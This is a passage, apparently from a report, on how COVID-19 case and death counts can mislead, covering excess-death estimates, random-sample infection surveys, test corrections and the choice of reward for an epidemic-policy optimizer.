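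The global estimates have the same weakness, but all of them are far above the official toll. For 2020 and 2021, Msemburi and colleagues estimated 14.8 million excess deaths, with a plausible range of 13.2 to 16.6 million, against 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Wang and colleagues estimated 18.2 million, and *The Economist* 18.0 million. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) extends the period to the end of 2023 and gives 22.1 million excess deaths against 7.0 million reported. The update hardly changed the estimate for 2021, but it lowered the estimated increase in deaths in 2020 from 8.0% to 6.2%.

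For every reported COVID-19 death, there was nearly one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine by 2023. WHO attributes the later part of this rise mainly to under-reporting after many countries stopped widespread testing. Official COVID-19 death counts, like case counts, therefore depend on testing, and a system rewarded for lowering them could also gain by testing less.

The global excess death figures are partly predictions, because only 100 countries had monthly national data on deaths from all causes for 2020 and 2021, including just 6 of the 47 in WHO's Africa region. For countries without data, WHO predicted total deaths from other variables, including the reported COVID-19 death rate and test positivity. A government that hides COVID-19 deaths and publishes no data on total deaths can therefore lower its own estimated excess. Excess deaths are an independent check on the count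 only when they are calculated from registered deaths.

### Deaths from infection, missed care and the response

Madden describes how Karlinsky and Kobak, who compiled death records from many countries, divide excess mortality into five parts: deaths caused directly by COVID-19; deaths from failures of an overloaded medical system; changes in deaths from other natural causes; changes in deaths from accidents, violence and overdoses; and deaths from extreme events such as wars and heat waves.

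Some of these changes are negative. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* notes that the total includes reductions in deaths from influenza and traffic. If 1,000 people die of COVID-19 in a region where distancing prevents 1,000 influenza deaths, the excess is zero. Karlinsky and Kobak suspect that in rich countries the drop in other infections outweighed the deaths from missed care, which would make excess mortality a lower bound on deaths from COVID-19. Analysts can usually date extreme events, so they can remove some of them from the data. Wang and colleagues dropped three weeks of the summer of 2020 from their western European data because of a heat wave.

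Separating direct from indirect deaths requires a model or detailed records of causes. *Mixed effects modelling of excess mortality and COVID-19 lockdowns in Thailand* reports that Chan and colleagues estimated 375,235 excess deaths in the United States in 2020. They attributed 83% to direct effects of the pandemic and 17%, or about 64,000 deaths, to indirect effects.

These deaths cannot all be blamed on policy, still less on a target for cases. A patient with chest pain may have stayed at home because the hospital had postponed routine care, because the government had ordered people to stay in, or because they feared catching the virus. Fear would have kept some people away under any policy. Only deaths that resulted from officials' efforts to meet a target, such as closing a clinic to prevent infections there, can be attributed to it. Estimating their number would require a comparison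 of deaths by cause in similar places with and without the target, which the American estimate does not include.

Whether deaths at home and in care homes are counted depends partly on how a COVID-19 death is defined. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, describe countries that counted a death only if the patient had tested positive, had been in hospital or had died within three or four weeks of the test. Under a hospital-only rule, sending a dying patient home keeps that death out of the official toll. Early in the pandemic, many deaths in long-term care in rich countries were also not attributed to COVID-19, which Wang and colleagues link to the shortage of tests. The all-cause total still includes these deaths and so reveals undercounting, but much of that undercounting resulted from the shortage of tests and would have occurred without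 any target.

An evaluator can learn more from excess deaths broken down by age, place and cause. More heart deaths at home and fewer heart patients in hospital would point to missed care, although some of those who died may have had undiagnosed COVID-19. Even a detailed breakdown will miss patients who die several years later because their cancer was diagnosed late, and those who survive with a disability.

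### Official and excess deaths in Central America

On official figures, the two richest countries in Central America suffered most from COVID-19. By April 2021, Panama had reported 1,459 deaths per million people and Costa Rica 617, while El Salvador had reported 324. Pearson, Prado and Colburn compared official deaths in 2020 with the number of deaths from all causes in excess of the 2015–2019 average. Their figures for El Salvador and Nicaragua cover only January to August.

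| Country | Excess deaths, 2020 | COVID-19 deaths, same period | Share of excess not recorded as COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador (to August) | 7,304 | 717 | 90% |
| Nicaragua (to August) | 7,875 | 2,565 | 67% |
| Guatemala | 12,639 | 4,813 | 62% |
| Costa Rica | 3,226 | 2,185 | 32% |
| Panama | 4,556 | 3,975 | 13% |

El Salvador reported about 110 deaths per million people over eight months, compared with Panama's 950 over the whole year. But El Salvador's excess deaths come to about 1,120 per million, slightly more than Panama's 1,080. A system that learned from the official figures would have rated El Salvador's policies far more successful than Panama's.

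A plain average is a crude baseline because deaths tend to rise as a population grows and ages. But that rise can't explain El Salvador's gap. Even if deaths would have been 5% above average anyway, about 5,900 excess deaths would remain.

El Salvador Now's *Ministry of Health recorded 14,898 excess deaths in El Salvador* (2025) reports ministry documents showing 14,898 more deaths across 2020 and 2021 than at the 2019 level. Some of this excess could come from care missed during the country's long, strict lockdown, but hospital records show that the official count also missed COVID-19 deaths. A study of social security records, described in a separate El Salvador Now article, found 1,234 COVID-19 deaths in just three hospitals between April and August 2020, 511 more than the government reported for the entire country.

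The hospital figures don't depend on a baseline and cover patients whose records listed COVID-19, so they show that the national count was incomplete. They don't show who left the deaths out or why. A Salvadoran doctor told Pearson and colleagues that the data were wrong, but added, "I do not know if it is being manipulated or not".

The Nicaraguan COVID-19 death figures appear to come from a group of doctors and citizens who kept their own tally because they distrusted the government's lower one. Confidencial (2020), a Nicaraguan news outlet, added up officially reported deaths from pneumonia, heart attacks, diabetes and hypertension and found over 6,000 more between January and August than in earlier years. An auditor can run the same check wherever a government publishes causes of death, since COVID-19 deaths missing from the official count are usually recorded under another cause.

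The gap between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths was sometimes larger elsewhere. Wang and colleagues estimated that Belarus had 85,600 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, against 5,580 reported COVID-19 deaths. Before 18 August 2021, Belarus never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day. Russia had 1.07 million excess deaths according to a register-based estimate, against 651,000 reported COVID-19 deaths.

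A high ratio of excess to reported deaths is weak evidence of concealment by itself. IHME estimated a ratio of 5.0 for Finland and 3.8 for Kazakhstan, although Finland has a much stronger reputation for open government. Finland reported so few COVID-19 deaths that a modest difference between excess and reported deaths produced a large ratio. That difference was about 65 deaths per 100,000 residents in Finland, 104 in Kazakhstan and 452 in Belarus.

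Tajikistan has the most striking ratio, 116, but its estimated excess death rate and Turkmenistan's are both identical to the rate for Central Asia as a whole. This suggests that the model assigned both countries the regional rate, in which case the ratio is weak evidence about Tajikistan itself.

### The apparent advantage of autocracies

Official figures showed lower COVID-19 death rates in autocracies than in democracies, and some researchers concluded that authoritarian governments were better at controlling the epidemic. Neumayer and Plümper tested whether autocracies still had lower death rates when measured by excess deaths instead of officially reported deaths.

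The study used monthly data from March 2020 to December 2021. Official deaths came from Our World in Data, excess deaths from the WHO, and the measure of democracy from an expert index ranging from 0 to 1. For each country and month, the study ran three regressions, with official deaths, excess deaths and the gap between the two as the outcomes.

A larger gap can have innocent causes, so the regressions controlled for the rate of new infections, median age, vaccination, income per head, the strictness of restrictions a month earlier and the effectiveness of the civil service. They also allowed for separate seasonal patterns in the northern and southern hemispheres, mainly because influenza almost disappeared. The table shows the difference, in monthly deaths per 100,000 people, associated with moving from the bottom of the democracy index to the top.

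| Outcome | 93 countries, excess from recorded deaths | 158 countries, some with modelled deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 deaths | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Excess deaths | −10.7 | −5.3 |
| Excess minus official deaths | −15.1 | −8.9 |

More democratic countries reported more COVID-19 deaths but had fewer excess deaths. The difference in excess deaths is significant only at the 10% level in the smaller sample, meaning that if democracy made no difference, chance would produce a difference this large in up to one in ten such studies. It isn't significant in the larger sample. The results therefore cast doubt on the idea that autocracies had fewer excess deaths, but they don't firmly establish that democracies did.

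The result for the gap is much stronger statistically, and is significant at the 1% level in both samples. No country scores exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers also compared the most autocratic and most democratic countries in their data. They differed by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 a month, or 6,350 a month in a country of 50 million. Two other democracy indices gave similar results. With a third, Polity, the relationship was weaker in the smaller sample and not significant in the larger one.

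The main difficulty is controlling for the severity of the epidemic, because in most countries the rate of new infections can only come from reported cases. If autocracies also missed more cases, the regression understated the severity of their epidemics, and some of the extra deaths from overloaded hospitals would look like concealed COVID-19 deaths. Controlling for the effectiveness of the civil service helps with countries that were too poor or disorganized to test, but it can't fully separate inability to test from unwillingness.

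Neumayer and Plümper accept that a correlation cannot prove intent in any particular country. They make an exception for Belarus, whose figures they consider plainly fabricated, and name Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia as likely cases because these countries strengthen the overall relationship. They also cite Turkey, which stopped publishing total deaths. Evaluators can't check the COVID-19 toll without that total, so they should treat withholding it as a warning in itself.

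### China's exit from zero-COVID

China kept its reported cases very low for almost three years. *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, a systematic review, dates the country's zero-COVID policy from 23 January 2020 to 6 December 2022. The policy relied on mass testing, quarantine and regional lockdowns. When it ended, the virus spread quickly through a population with little immunity from past infection. Most people were vaccinated, but two doses of the widely used CoronaVac were only 55% effective against death among people aged 80 and over before the Omicron variant. Omicron weakened that protection further.

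In December 2022, Chinese health officials said they would count as COVID-19 deaths only those from pneumonia or respiratory failure caused by the infection. This excluded people whose infection had fatally worsened a heart condition or another illness. On 14 January 2023, they announced a broader figure of about 60,000 deaths since 8 December, of which roughly 5,500 met the narrow definition. This figure covered only deaths in hospitals.

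Independent estimates are many times higher. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* estimates 1.87 million excess deaths in the first two months. The researchers had no national death register. They took obituaries from three universities in Beijing and the northern province of Heilongjiang and used internet search data to extrapolate the increase in deaths to other regions, according to *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*. University communities may differ from the rest of the population in age, health and medical care, so the estimate could be far off.

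The systematic review found four national estimates, all based on indirect methods, ranging from 0.71 to 1.87 million deaths. Even the lowest is about twelve times the official 60,000. Part of the difference arises because the official figure covers a shorter period and only deaths in hospitals, but both limits were also choices about what to count. Two studies of death records, from one town and one district in Shanghai, found excess mortality of 154% and 174%, meaning that deaths more than doubled.

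These deaths do not show that zero-COVID increased deaths overall. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* used searches for mourning and funeral terms as a substitute for death records. It estimated that about 1.48 million fewer people than expected died while the policy was in force, and that the total was still 767,000 below expected once the surge was included. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers may be imprecise. Liu (2023) instead estimated more than a million excess deaths in China in each year from 2020, using the 2015–2019 average as the baseline. Because China's population is ageing fast, that method counts some ordinary deaths of old age as excess.

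An evaluation of zero-COVID using data only through November 2022 would have missed the surge that followed. Officials rewarded for low current cases would have received no credit for vaccinating more people over 80 before the exit, because the benefit came only once the virus spread. A fair evaluation needs to follow deaths until after the restrictions end and compare them with the deaths expected under a realistic alternative, such as a slower exit with better protection for the elderly.

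### Low counts and low mortality in Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand also pursued very low case counts, and their death registers confirm that they kept infections low. Wang and colleagues estimated that in 2020 and 2021 Australia, which reported 2,250 COVID-19 deaths, had 18,100 fewer deaths than expected, and New Zealand, which reported 51, had 872 fewer. Msemburi and colleagues also found low excess mortality in both countries over the same period. If officials had reached low counts by missing many infections, excess deaths should have risen as they did in Belarus.

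The two countries also help separate the effects of restrictions from those of the virus. They had long periods of strict measures and almost no infections, so if the measures had immediately caused many deaths, the increase should have been visible. *The World Mortality Dataset* found a consistent fall in deaths from all causes, and a drop in other respiratory infections probably explains much of it. This is good evidence that strict measures need not raise mortality in the short term, at least in rich island countries that could close their borders. Short-term mortality is a poor measure of the harm from lost schooling, or from illnesses that doctors would otherwise have caught earlier.

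Both sets of estimates stop in December 2021, before most Australians and New Zealanders had been exposed to the virus. According to WHO's 2026 report, excess mortality in some countries of the Western Pacific stayed low under strict containment, then rose in 2022 as restrictions eased and Omicron spread. Australia and New Zealand delayed most of their infections until after they had vaccinated the great majority of adults, including elderly people. That delay was valuable because vaccinated people were less likely to die if they caught the virus.

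## Measuring infections independently of routine testing

Death registers can expose a false fall in reported cases, but often only months later. A random-sample survey can do it within weeks. Its organizers choose people from a list covering nearly the whole population, test them whether or not they feel ill, and calculate what share is infected. Closing test sites or narrowing testing criteria lowers the case count but doesn't change this share unless it also changes how far the disease spreads.

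### Random-sample swab surveys

The UK government paid for two large surveys of this kind. REACT-1 chose people aged five and over from the National Health Service's list of patients in England, invited them by letter and posted a swab kit to those who signed up. It sent 14.0 million invitations over 19 rounds between May 2020 and March 2022 and received 2.5 million valid swabs, according to *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias* (Atchison, Gilby and colleagues, 2025).

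The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran the COVID-19 Infection Survey across the whole UK. The statistics regulator later asked Patrick Sturgis, a survey methodologist at the London School of Economics, to review it. *External review by Patrick Sturgis* describes how fieldworkers visited each household weekly for a month and then monthly. They collected swabs from everyone aged two and over who agreed, and blood from a random subset of those over 15. Participants received vouchers worth £50 for enrolling and, at first, £25 for each later round.

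This design was expensive. The Office for National Statistics' *FOI Ref*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, gives the direct cost as £988.5 million. Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors, reports that the survey had analysed more than 11 million swabs by March 2023. That works out to about £90 per swab, including the visits, vouchers and blood samples. The full cost of REACT-1 is less clear. REF 2021, a national assessment of university research, lists £4.4 million from the health department for REACT research, which seems far too little to have covered the laboratory work.

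The surveys were most useful when routine testing changed. England opened testing to the wider community on 2 July 2020. By comparing reported cases with REACT-1, Eales and colleagues estimated that the share of infections reported rose from about 20% in May and June to about 30% from August to December. That alone would have raised the case count by about half if infections had stayed level.

The share of infections reported as cases was falling in early 2022. *Twin peaks* (Elliott, Eales and colleagues, 2022) estimated that 6.37% of people in England would have tested positive in March, the highest level in any round of REACT-1. The government ended free home tests and closed its test sites on 1 April, according to *A 12-month projection to September 2022 of the COVID-19 epidemic*. REACT-1 collected its last swabs the day before. That left the ONS survey, which the Office for Statistics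 Regulation's *COVID-19 Infection Survey Statistics* called the most up-to-date, reliable estimate of infections in the community.

### People who do not respond

Inviting people to a survey at random does not guarantee that those who take part are a random sample. The ONS first approached 20,276 households that had taken part in its earlier surveys, and 51% joined. From August 2020 it invited 1.4 million households from a national address list, and 13% registered.

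Sturgis considered the 51% response rate misleading because many households had refused the earlier surveys. Allowing for those refusals, it was closer to 25%. The ONS also published an individual response rate of 91% for England, but this counted only people in households that had already joined. Counting everyone would have given a rate of about 10%.

A low response rate causes bias only if infected people are more or less likely to take part than others. Sturgis gives the approximate size of the bias as

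bias ≈ σ / p

Here p is the response rate and σ is the covariance between infection and willingness to respond, which is negative if infected people respond less. Suppose 2% of people are infected, and that 10% of infected people and 13% of uninfected people take part. Then σ is 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.10 − 0.13), or −0.00059, and p is 12.9%. The bias, σ/p, is −0.45 percentage points, so the survey estimate is 1.55% instead of 2%. If the response rates were 49% and 52%, the same three-point gap would lower the estimate only to 1.9%.

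Sturgis thought the ONS survey would still measure changes in infection accurately, because σ probably varied little over time. But the bias also depends on the response rate, which in REACT-1 fell from 30.5% in the first round to 11.7% in summer 2021. That fall would have made the bias 2.6 times as large even if σ had stayed the same.

Atchison and colleagues concluded that REACT-1 probably underestimated infections. Young people, men, ethnic minorities and residents of poor areas were underrepresented, and some of these groups were infected more often. Weighting the results by age, sex and area corrects part of this bias, but it can't help if, for example, the 20-year-olds who respond are more cautious than those who don't.

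Paying people to take part raised response rates. In a randomized experiment in autumn 2021, 3.4% of invited people aged 18 to 22 returned a swab when offered no payment, compared with 8.1% when offered £10, 11.9% when offered £20 and 18.2% when offered £30. Rewording the letters and reminders had little effect.

### Correcting for imperfect tests

Some infected people test negative, and some uninfected people test positive. Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. The observed positive share is therefore

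observed share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

true prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The antibody test in *Characterisation of infection-induced SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence amongst children and adolescents in North Carolina* had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 99%. If 10% of a sample tests positive, the true prevalence is 0.09 / 0.835, or 10.8%. Out of 1,000 people, the test misses about 17 infections and gives about nine false positives. The correction is small because the false positives offset roughly half of the missed infections.

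At low prevalence, false positives can outnumber true positives. If 1.5% of people test positive, the true prevalence is 0.005 / 0.835, or 0.6%. Out of 1,000 people, six have been infected and the test detects five of them, but it also gives ten false positives among the other 994, so two-thirds of the positive results are wrong.

A small error in specificity then makes a large difference. The same 1.5% implies a prevalence of 1.2% if the specificity is 99.5%, and zero if it is 98.5%. Checking the test on 500 uninfected samples doesn't measure specificity precisely enough to distinguish these cases. *Seroprevalence of IgG antibodies against SARS-CoV-2 among the general population*, a national survey in India, therefore made the correction with the manufacturers' figures and repeated it with the lowest figures from outside validation studies. If the formula gives a negative number, the survey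 found fewer positives than expected from false positives alone, and the analyst should report zero with an upper limit.

Low prevalence made REACT-1's results hard to interpret in the summer of 2020, when Elliott and colleagues counted 54 positives among 162,821 swabs. A specificity of 99.9% would have produced about 163 false positives, so the real specificity must have been about 99.96% or higher. Within that range, anywhere from none to all of the 54 could have been false positives. By March 2022, more than 6% of swabs were positive, and an error of this size no longer mattered.

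### From prevalence to the ascertainment rate

A swab survey measures how many people are infected at one time, whereas the case count records new infections. If infections have been fairly steady for a few weeks and false positives are negligible, an analyst can convert one to the other:

new infections per day = positive share × population / (sensitivity × days positive)

Suppose the town that cut its testing has 500,000 residents, and a survey a few weeks later finds 70 positives among 2,000 swabs, or 3.5%. If the test has 79% sensitivity and people stay positive for 14 days, as Eales and colleagues assumed, the town has about 11,100 new infections a week. It reported 2,200 cases that week, so its ascertainment rate is about 20%, down from 40% before the cut.

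The margin of error comes mostly from the small number of positives. With 2,000 swabs, the 95% range for the positive share is 2.7% to 4.3%, which implies between 8,500 and 13,600 infections and an ascertainment rate between 16% and 26%. If infections had fallen by 45%, as the case count suggested, the survey would have found only about 35 positives. A small survey is therefore enough to show that the apparent fall was false. Detecting the 10% rise in infections that the testing cut caused would take about 50,000 swabs before the cut and another 50,000 after it, each covering a tenth of the town.

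More swabs would not remove the uncertainty about how long people test positive. If the true figure is 10 days, the town has 15,500 infections a week and an ascertainment rate of 14%. An error in this figure affects the surveys before and after the cut equally, so the halving of ascertainment would still be visible. A new variant that arrived between the surveys and changed how long people test positive would distort the comparison.

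### Antibody surveys in the United States and elsewhere

Antibodies in the blood reveal past infections, including unnoticed ones. England's REACT-2 survey posted home antibody tests to people in six rounds between June 2020 and May 2021, as described in *Long-term health impacts of COVID-19 among 242,712 adults in England*. Such surveys also allow rough comparisons between countries. *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022* compares national antibody surveys with cumulative reported cases. The median was 51 infections per reported case in the third quarter of 2020 and 10.5 a year later, when regional medians ranged from 1.8 in the rich countries of the Americas to 177 in Africa.

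*Seroprevalence of Infection-Induced SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* (Clarke, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used the CDC's repeated survey of blood left over from tests at commercial laboratories. The survey tested for antibodies that the body makes against the virus's nucleocapsid protein after infection, but not after any of the vaccines then authorized in the United States. Researchers later compared the growth in the prevalence of these antibodies with reported cases in 32 states and with hospital admissions nationwide. The Delta variant was dominant in the autumn of 2021, and Omicron was dominant the following winter.

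| Age | Infections per reported case, autumn | Infections per reported case, winter | Infections per admission, autumn | Infections per admission, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 77 | 258 |
| 18–49 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 22 | 119 |
| 50–69 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 42 |
| 70 and over | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 10 |

For all ages combined, the ascertainment rate fell from about 58% to 35%. Daily reported cases rose more than fourfold between the two periods, while daily infections rose more than sevenfold. This could happen without anyone manipulating the counts, because Omicron infections were often milder and health authorities seldom learned the results of home tests. The share of people with symptoms who took a home test rose from 5.7% to 20.1%.

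The autumn figure of 1.1 for adults under 50 is too uncertain to show that nearly all their infections were reported. It relies on a count of new infections calculated by subtracting one large estimate from another. About 25.3 million people in this age group had been infected by September and 27.6 million by December, a difference of 2.2 million with a 95% range of 0.4 to 4.1 million. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.9, and a ratio below 1 would mean more cases than infections. The evidence that ascertainment fell in this age group is still strong, because it was the only one whose autumn and winter ranges did not overlap. There is no clear evidence of a change for people aged 70 and over.

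These ranges account only for sampling error. The survey could not detect reinfections, which became more common with Omicron, so it probably underestimated infections in the winter. People who have blood taken at a clinic also tend to have better access to medical care than others.

Antibodies also fade. *Seroprevalence of Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies Following the Omicron BA.1 Wave*, a Slovenian study, cites work in which nucleocapsid antibodies often became undetectable within five to seven months. With the test used in the American survey, however, half of infected people still tested positive after about two years. If a survey switches to a test that stops detecting old infections sooner, its results could show a fall in the number of people ever infected, which is impossible in a stable population.

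### Hospital admissions as a cheaper substitute

Better Statistics, a British campaign group, proposed replacing the ONS survey with an estimate from hospital data. The survey would run long enough to establish the ratio of infections in the population to infected patients in hospital, and officials would then multiply the number of patients by that ratio. Sturgis rejected the idea because new variants and seasonal changes in who is in hospital would alter the ratio, and officials could not tell when it had changed without the survey.

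The American data support this objection. Total admissions were only about a third higher in the winter period than in the autumn period, but infections were more than five times as high. Multiplying winter admissions by the autumn ratio of infections to admissions would have missed more than three-quarters of the winter infections.

The case for using admissions to measure severe illness is better. In The Hill's *Counting cases is not the way to measure the COVID-19 pandemic*, the physician Rajiv Bhatia argued in 2020 that officials should follow admissions because hospitals' criteria varied little and they tested everyone admitted with fever, cough or breathing difficulties. He noted that the CDC had stopped counting individual cases a few months into the 2009 influenza pandemic and reported admissions and deaths instead. Bhatia also thought that admissions were roughly proportional to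 infections, which may have been reasonable before vaccines but was badly wrong by the winter of 2021.

### Why test positivity does not repair the count

Test positivity would measure prevalence only if the people tested were a random sample, even though it seems to correct for the amount of testing. Elliott and colleagues found that in March 2022, 27.6% of people with classic COVID-19 symptoms were infected, compared with 2.6% of those without symptoms. At those rates, positivity is about 15% if half the people tested have classic symptoms and the rest have none, but 7.6% if only a fifth have symptoms. An agency could therefore halve positivity by inviting more people without symptoms to get tested, without preventing any infections.

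Cases and positivity can move in opposite directions. Bhatia's article compares the American peaks of April and July 2020. Reported cases more than doubled between the two, while weekly admissions fell from 10 to 8 per 100,000 people. Testing increased almost fivefold over roughly the same period, so positivity must have fallen by about half. If admissions are the best guide to the change in infections, reported cases rose even though infections fell, and positivity fell more than infections did.

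### Correcting for delays

Recent case counts are too low until late reports arrive. The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides the number of cases reported so far by the share normally reported by that point. If half of all results arrive within two days of the swab and the agency has received 300 cases from Monday's swabs by Wednesday, it estimates that Monday's total will be 600.

This works only while the delay stays the same. If laboratories slow down so that only 30% of results arrive within two days, the agency will have 180 cases and estimate 360 instead of 600, a false fall of 40%. To notice the slowdown, analysts need the swab date and the report date for every case. They should also keep each day's version of the data to check how much their estimates later changed.

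Infections also take different lengths of time to become cases. The equation for reported cases in the first section used a single delay, but a more realistic version spreads infections over several weeks:

C(t) = a × [w(0) × I(t) + w(1) × I(t − 1) + w(2) × I(t − 2) + …]

C is reported cases, a is the ascertainment rate and I is new infections. Each w is the share of reported infections that take that number of weeks to enter the count. Analysts estimate these shares from patients whose dates are known, then look for the series of infections that best reproduces the reported cases. This method, called deconvolution, can reconstruct the timing of infections, but estimating a requires an independent measure of infections.

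Analysts also have to align the case count with the survey. In England, cases lagged REACT-1 by three days in 2020, but Eales and colleagues found that they ran seven days ahead of the survey in the first half of 2021 and one day behind it from September 2021. When infections double every week, a seven-day alignment error makes the estimated ascertainment rate twice or half its true value.

### Wastewater and sentinel clinics

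Many infected people shed the virus in their stool, so laboratories can track an epidemic by measuring viral genetic material in sewage. A sample from a treatment plant covers everyone connected to the plant, including people who would never take a test. Wastewater results can agree well with other measures. CIDRAP's *Survey* reports that, for part of the pandemic, the share of American adults who said they had tested positive at home followed a similar course to wastewater readings and institutional testing.

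Wastewater monitoring is better for tracking trends than for counting infections. The amount of virus an infected person sheds varies with the stage of infection and may change with a new variant, and heavy rain dilutes the sample. If a variant doubled shedding, the reading would double even if the number of infections stayed the same. Wastewater monitoring also misses households with septic tanks.

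Sentinel clinics are chosen to test patients by a fixed rule, such as swabbing everyone with a cough and fever, regardless of the testing criteria used elsewhere. Suppose a clinic with 10,000 registered patients sees 100 people with these symptoms in a week and 20% test positive, giving a rate of 20 cases per 10,000 patients. If 50 come the following week and 20% again test positive, the rate has halved although positivity has not changed. The clinic must therefore report how many people came with symptoms as well as how many tested positive.

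Sentinel clinics miss people who don't seek care. A worker who avoids a test because they can't afford to isolate may avoid the clinic for the same reason, so sentinel data are weaker than a random survey when test avoidance is the suspected problem.

### How someone could manipulate these measures

All four methods make it harder to lower the result by restricting tests, but the people who run them still make choices that affect it. The table lists possible ways to manipulate the results, not documented cases.

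| Measure | How someone could lower the result | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Swab survey | Stop paying the groups least likely to respond, or pause during a wave | Fix dates and payments in advance and publish response rates by age and area |
| Antibody survey | Change to a test that misses old infections, or assume a convenient specificity | Run old and new tests on the same samples and publish the uncorrected results |
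| Wastewater | Drop plants in badly affected districts, or sample after heavy rain | Fix the plants and sampling days, and measure the flow |
| Sentinel clinics | Recruit practices in healthier areas, or swab fewer of the sickest patients | Choose practices at random and record every eligible patient, tested or not |

Some of these distortions can happen without any intent to mislead. REACT-1 collected no swabs for most of December 2020, so it could not estimate that month's peak. Choices such as when to collect swabs should be made by a body that isn't responsible for epidemic policy, before anyone knows which option would give the lowest estimate.

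### Which programmes still run in 2026

Both British swab surveys have ended. After REACT-1 ended, the government reduced the Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey by about a quarter, to 300,000 tests a month, following a plan that health minister Throup (2022) described in *Coronavirus*, a reply to a parliamentary question. The ONS survey's last weekly release, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2023), came out on 24 March 2023. UKHSA, the UK's public health protection agency, said that surveillance had to remain "proportionate and cost effective". A winter study in England and Scotland followed, with results every two weeks from 7 December 2023 to 14 March 2024, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics in development*.

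US states no longer report individual COVID-19 cases to the CDC. The agency still publishes weekly estimates of illnesses, outpatient visits, hospital admissions and deaths, but it models them from the number of hospital patients with a positive laboratory test. Its estimates of milder illness therefore depend on the ratio of milder illnesses to hospitalizations, which can change quickly, as it did in the winter of 2021.

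Restarting a survey during an emergency takes time. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that the ONS survey began only on 26 April 2020, more than a month into the national lockdown and around the peak of the first wave. Anyone wanting to check a learned optimizer against current infections in Britain would need to commission a survey before the system starts making recommendations. At the ONS survey's average cost, each round of 2,000 swabs would come to about £180,000.

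## Choosing what the optimizer is rewarded for

A survey can show whether infections rose or fell, but the designer of a learned optimizer still has to choose one or more measurable quantities for the reward function and decide how much each counts. Training does not account for anything the designer leaves out.

The choice changes which policies look good. The economist Emily Oster, in *Should We Be Counting COVID Cases?*, separates two ways of preventing serious illness:

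serious illness = infections × share of infections that become serious

Masks and closures reduce infections, antiviral drugs reduce the share of infections that become serious, and vaccines do both. Suppose a town expects 10,000 infections, 200 of them serious. A mask campaign that prevents 10% of infections, roughly the effect Oster cites from a randomized trial in Bangladesh, would prevent 20 serious illnesses. A drug that is 89% effective and reaches a quarter of the people who need it would prevent about 45 serious illnesses but no infections. An optimizer would choose the masks if rewarded for reducing infections and the drug if rewarded for reducing serious illness.

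Oster wanted policy to focus on serious illness, but accepted that others prioritized preventing infections because the disease's long-term effects were still unknown. The reported count is the wrong reward even for preventing infections. Oster thought wider rapid testing might reduce infections as much as vaccines, but it would also raise the count.

### How the candidates compare

Eales and colleagues measured the delays below for cases, admissions and deaths in England in 2020. These delays don't include the time needed to process reports.

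| Objective | Delay behind infections | How it can improve while health does not | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 3 days | Less testing | Severity, and infections nobody found |
| Hospital admissions | 19 days | Stricter admission rules, less testing on arrival | People who fall ill or die at home |
| Intensive-care occupancy | Longer than admissions | Full units turn patients away, or patients die sooner | Everyone outside intensive care |
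| Deaths | 26 days | Narrower definition of a COVID-19 death, or a flattering baseline | Age at death, lasting illness |
| Years of healthy life | Years, unless a model estimates them | Convenient assumptions about lasting illness | Income and schooling |
| Social and economic cost | Weeks to decades | Count only the costs that are easy to measure | Health |

*Variation in US Hospital Mortality Rates for Patients Admitted With COVID-19* found that, early in the pandemic, counties' reported case rates had a correlation of 0.88 with their death rates a month later. This is some evidence for using case counts to compare places, but not for rewarding an agency for lowering its count.

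Delay is a smaller problem in training than in government, because a simulator can run forward until the deaths occur. But designers usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a death 26 days after a decision counts 77% as much as an immediate one. With a factor of 0.95, it counts only 26% as much, so training favours policies that save money now but lead to more deaths next month.

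Intensive-care occupancy responds slowly because it includes patients who arrived weeks ago. If a tenth of patients leave each day and no new ones arrive, occupancy takes about a week to halve. Occupancy also falls when patients die, so a reward based on it alone is the same for a death as for a recovery.

Deaths are harder to hide where registration is reliable, but a plain total counts the death of a 25-year-old the same as that of a 90-year-old. Health economists often use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) instead. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, through early death or through time spent ill or disabled. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) compares six RL studies that weigh health against economic cost, and only one, by Nguyen and Prokopenko, measures health in DALYs. Its reward is the dollar value of the DALYs that social distancing averts, minus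 the cost of the distancing, and it tests values of $10,000, $50,000 and $100,000 per DALY. Restrictions that avert 1,000 DALYs for $30 million are worthwhile at $50,000 per DALY but not at $10,000.

Rewarding an optimizer for reducing disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) would make it less likely to neglect lasting illness, which counts of deaths and admissions miss. The main objection is ethical. Old people have fewer years to lose, so a system that minimizes DALYs will protect care homes less than one that minimizes deaths, if care homes and younger people compete for the same resources. DALYs are also hard to estimate in a new epidemic because nobody knows how long survivors will stay ill. The designer has to guess, and the guess can change which policy the optimizer selects.

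Economic indicators, like reported case counts, can diverge from what they are meant to measure. In 2020 many European governments paid employers to keep idle workers on the payroll, which held unemployment down even though the work had stopped. An optimizer rewarded for low unemployment would therefore underestimate the economic harm of closures. It would also ignore lost schooling, which takes decades to affect earnings.

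### The CDC's change of measures in 2022

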